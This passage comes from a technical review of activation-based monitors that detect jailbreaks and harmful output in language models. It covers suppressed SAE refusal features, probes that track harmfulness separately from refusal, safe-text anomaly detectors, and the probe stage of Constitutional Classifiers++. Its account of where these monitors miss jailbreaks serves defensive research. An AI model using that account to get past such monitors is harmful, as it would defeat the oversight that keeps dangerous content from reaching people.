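Here $\alpha$ measures how well the model's activation aligns with the feature's encoder, $\gamma$ is the total amount by which other active features suppress the feature, and SC is the share of refusals that depended on the feature. The $z$ means that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are given in standard deviations from the mean across features that passed the refusal test.

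On Qwen3 8B, four of the five features with the highest CAP lost activity under the jailbreaks. But six of all ten features did, so five picked at random would include at least four of those six 26% of the time. Ranking features by how closely their output direction matched the model's refusal direction put only one of the six in the top five.

The score is also flawed because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. On Gemma 3 4B, the feature with the largest reported fall has a CAP of 0.353, although its alignment and suppression are both about 0.7 standard deviations below average. Four other features on that model have higher scores, up to 9.8, but the comparison of activity before and after the jailbreaks omits them. The evidence that CAP finds suppressed features is therefore weaker than the ranking suggests.

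$\alpha$ and $\gamma$ may be more useful to a monitor separately than as a product. Suppose the rest of the model raises a feature's reading to 5 and other features lower it by 4. The activation $\alpha$ already includes both effects, so $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 4. If the feature fires only above 2, an alarm based on it reads zero. A detector that takes $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ as separate inputs can add them and recover the 5.

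Swain and Dutta trained a linear probe on these quantities for the 50 candidates on Gemma 2 2B. It separated refused requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.657 for a probe on the same features' activity. This suggests the features' thresholds discard useful information. But the activity probe may have been a weak baseline, since it scored 0.421 on Qwen3 8B, worse than chance. The test also contained no successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that the probe would catch them.

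No single feature controlled refusal. When the researchers returned one suppressed feature to its earlier level on Gemma 2 2B, the model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases.

### Monitoring harm instead of refusal

A monitor that watches refusal features depends on the process that a jailbreak disrupts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models also represent whether a request is harmful, and do so along a different direction from refusal. Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The harmfulness signal also survived training that taught the model to comply.

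The harmfulness and refusal signals are clearest at different tokens. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, group by whether the model will refuse. A monitor that reads only the final token may therefore learn to detect refusal rather than harmfulness, although the DeepMind team's dense probes did well at that token even on unseen jailbreaks.

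Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. Across several kinds of jailbreak, it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned for moderation. On persuasion jailbreaks, it was 75% accurate on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

According to a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A single refusal direction therefore covers more kinds of harm, but it may fade during a jailbreak. An operator could instead monitor harmfulness directions, which are more likely to persist, but may need several of them to cover different categories.

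SAE features show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared successful jailbreaks with plainly worded versions that the model refused. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusal features were 40% less active on the jailbreaks, while harm features were only 10% less active. On Gemma 2 2B, harm features also weakened substantially, with a 49% drop compared with 73% for refusal features.

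Yeo and colleagues also trained a probe on a handful of refusal features and reported that it generalised much better to jailbreaks than a dense probe. But they counted "harmless" as the correct answer for a successful jailbreak, because they wanted the probe to track refusal. For an operator who wants to catch these requests, the result points the other way:

| Requests flagged as harmful | Refusal-feature probe | Dense linear probe |
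|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, plain harmful requests | 88% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B, successful jailbreaks | 15% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain harmful requests | 83% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks | 34% | 97% |

The refusal-feature probe missed most of the jailbreaks on both models. The dense probe scored 97% on Llama, but the test had no harmless prompts, so a detector could score well by flagging almost everything. A probe on randomly chosen features flagged 99% of both groups on that model.

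### Detecting harm from safe text alone

All of these detectors need examples of harm, refusal or both, and new attacks may not resemble those examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector only on safe examples and has it flag whatever looks unusual.

This is difficult with thousands of features because a text can be unusual in so many ways. The researchers rely on local sparsity, meaning that safe texts of a similar kind tend to activate the same small set of features. A detector then has far fewer dimensions to learn. In five of their six models, between 18 and 41 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among the most common features in a typical group of texts, compared with 16,384 features in the full SAE.

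For each model, they collected about 206,000 safe examples and recorded the activation at the last token of the model's response. The examples included correct refusals of attacks, so the detector targets harmful responses rather than harmful requests. They trained an SAE on the activations, sorted the examples into 50 to 200 groups with similar feature activity, and computed each group's average. They also made a list $M$ of the features that fired most often on safe text.

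To score a new response with feature activities $z$, the simpler version of the detector finds the group with the nearest average, $\mu$, and adds up the differences on the listed features:

$$s = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_j|$$

Suppose the list has three features, the group's averages are 4, 2 and 0, and a new response has activities of 4, 0 and 3. The differences are 0, 2 and 3, so the score is 5. A missing feature raises the score just as an unexpected one does, so this detector could in principle respond when a feature is suppressed. But a feature that fires only on harmful text won't be on the list, so the score ignores it.

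A second version adjusts the SAE slightly for each group and uses its reconstruction error as the score. Chen and colleagues compared both versions with a Gaussian mixture (a standard statistical model of normal data) fitted to the raw activations, and with a dense linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples. The table gives recall at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks.

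| Model | Distance from safe average | Reconstruction error | Gaussian mixture, no SAE | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 67.5% | 68.5% | 66.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 45.0% | 38.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.9% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 53.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26.4% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28.7% | 35.9% | 34.3% | 87.6% |

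The supervised probe caught far more harm on every model, though the difference looks small in AUROC. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the probe caught twice as much harm as the distance score, but their AUROCs were 0.972 and 0.937. The comparison favours the probe because it assumes that the operator already has labelled examples of the harm, whereas the safe-text detector is meant for harm that nobody has labelled yet.

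The SAE's contribution is also unclear. Over the five larger models, the distance score averaged an AUROC of 0.904, and the Gaussian mixture averaged 0.903 without any SAE. However, another method, which measures distance from group averages, improved from 0.692 to 0.806 with SAE features, so they can help a weak method.

Choosing a separate list of common features for each group lowered the distance score's average from 0.904 to 0.790. This is some evidence against the local-sparsity explanation, which suggests that separate lists should work at least as well as a shared one.

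### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

A detector of unusual text does not distinguish harmful text from text that is merely unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues set the distance score's threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe examples, then tested it on two harmless collections absent from its training data, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. It flagged between 12% and 92% of these texts, depending on the model. Adding them to the test lowered AUROC to between 0.265 and 0.750. On the models where it fell below 0.5, harmless but unfamiliar text tended to score higher than harmful text.

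Half of the harmful examples fell into two to nine groups, and half of the unfamiliar harmless ones fell into one to three other groups. The researchers therefore rescaled the distance score separately in each group, using labels for 1% of the examples of each kind. This raised the score's AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986 and cut false alarms on the new collections to 4.1% or less.

That 1% is about 3,100 labelled harmful examples, which many operators would find enough to train an ordinary probe. The repaired method no longer works from safe text alone. The harmless test examples also came from the same two collections as the labelled ones, so the false alarms could return on a third, unfamiliar collection. Chen and colleagues advise against completely replacing a supervised detector with this kind.

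### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which combines two supervised detectors. One is a dense linear probe on the protected model's activations. The other is an external classifier, a separate language model that classifies the text of the conversation.

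In the main experiments, the probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. Probes on fewer layers did worse, so useful evidence is spread across layers as well as across directions within a layer. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues) likewise combines individual neurons from many layers into one detector of harmful content.

The probe has to judge a response while the model is still writing it, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe to call that text harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens and giving each average $\bar z_t$ a weight in the training error:

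$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If the harmless opening of a harmful exchange scores −4 and a later part scores 3, their weights are about 0.1% and 99.9%, so the opening has almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious passage, so the probe learns to avoid brief false alarms.

The researchers set each detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people paid to look for jailbreaks, had tried to obtain dangerous information. The training data included no exchanges from these red-teamers. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attempts produced harmful information without being stopped. The probe did better than a very small external classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Some attempts would have failed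 without any detector, so the 1.4% is not the probe's miss rate.

A weighted average of the probe's score and the Haiku-based classifier's score gave the best result, clearly better than either detector alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which can inflate results, but equal weights did almost as well.

The production system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange and calls the external classifier only when the probe's score is high enough. It then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic that blocked nothing, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so it would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the classifier. It needed about a fortieth of the computation that a single external classifier would need to read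 everything.

A first stage can raise many false alarms, so its task is easier than blocking requests directly. But it must give every harmful exchange at least a moderately high score, because only high-scoring exchanges go on to the second stage. A single SAE feature can't do this if it stays at zero on some harmful exchanges.

Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the production system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier two-stage system without the probe had five in 569,000. At that rate, one would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The red-teaming therefore shows that the production system held up well while using much less compute, but it doesn't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

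### Why different errors help

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's can correct such mistakes. If the probe gives a chemistry student's question a high score and the classifier gives it a low one, the average may stay below the threshold. Averaging would not help if both detectors reacted to the same technical vocabulary, because both would flag the question.

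The size of the benefit depends on how closely the errors are correlated, as it does when a monitor adds up several features. Suppose two detectors have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. The noise in their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If harm raises each detector's score by 2.5, either detector alone catches 57% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false-positive rate. Averaging the two scores raises this to 59% when $\rho$ is 0.9 and to 78% when $\rho$ is 0.3. If harm raises the second detector's score by only 2, the average still catches 68% when $\rho$ is 0.3. Adding a weaker detector can therefore help more than adding a stronger one that makes mostly the same mistakes as the first.

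Cunningham and colleagues give this explanation for their result. They found that the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the same exchanges, was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two external classifiers. Pairing the two external classifiers also brought only a modest gain.

The explanation is plausible, but the probe was a better detector than the very small classifier, so it might have helped the Haiku-based classifier more even if its errors had been no more independent. The correlation also covers all the scores, whereas the benefit depends on whether the detectors miss different attacks and raise different false alarms.

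None of these detectors uses SAE features, so the gain from combining them is not direct evidence of what features would add. To test this, researchers would need to add a pooled SAE probe to the dense probe and the external classifier, hold the false-positive rate fixed and measure the change in recall on unseen jailbreaks. An SAE probe reads the same activations as the dense probe, so the two may share many errors. Tillman and Mossing found no substantial gain when they combined a pooled SAE probe with another probe on the same model. A gain may be more likely on translated and encoded prompts, where Anthropic's earlier bioweapon classifiers did better with SAE features than with raw activations.
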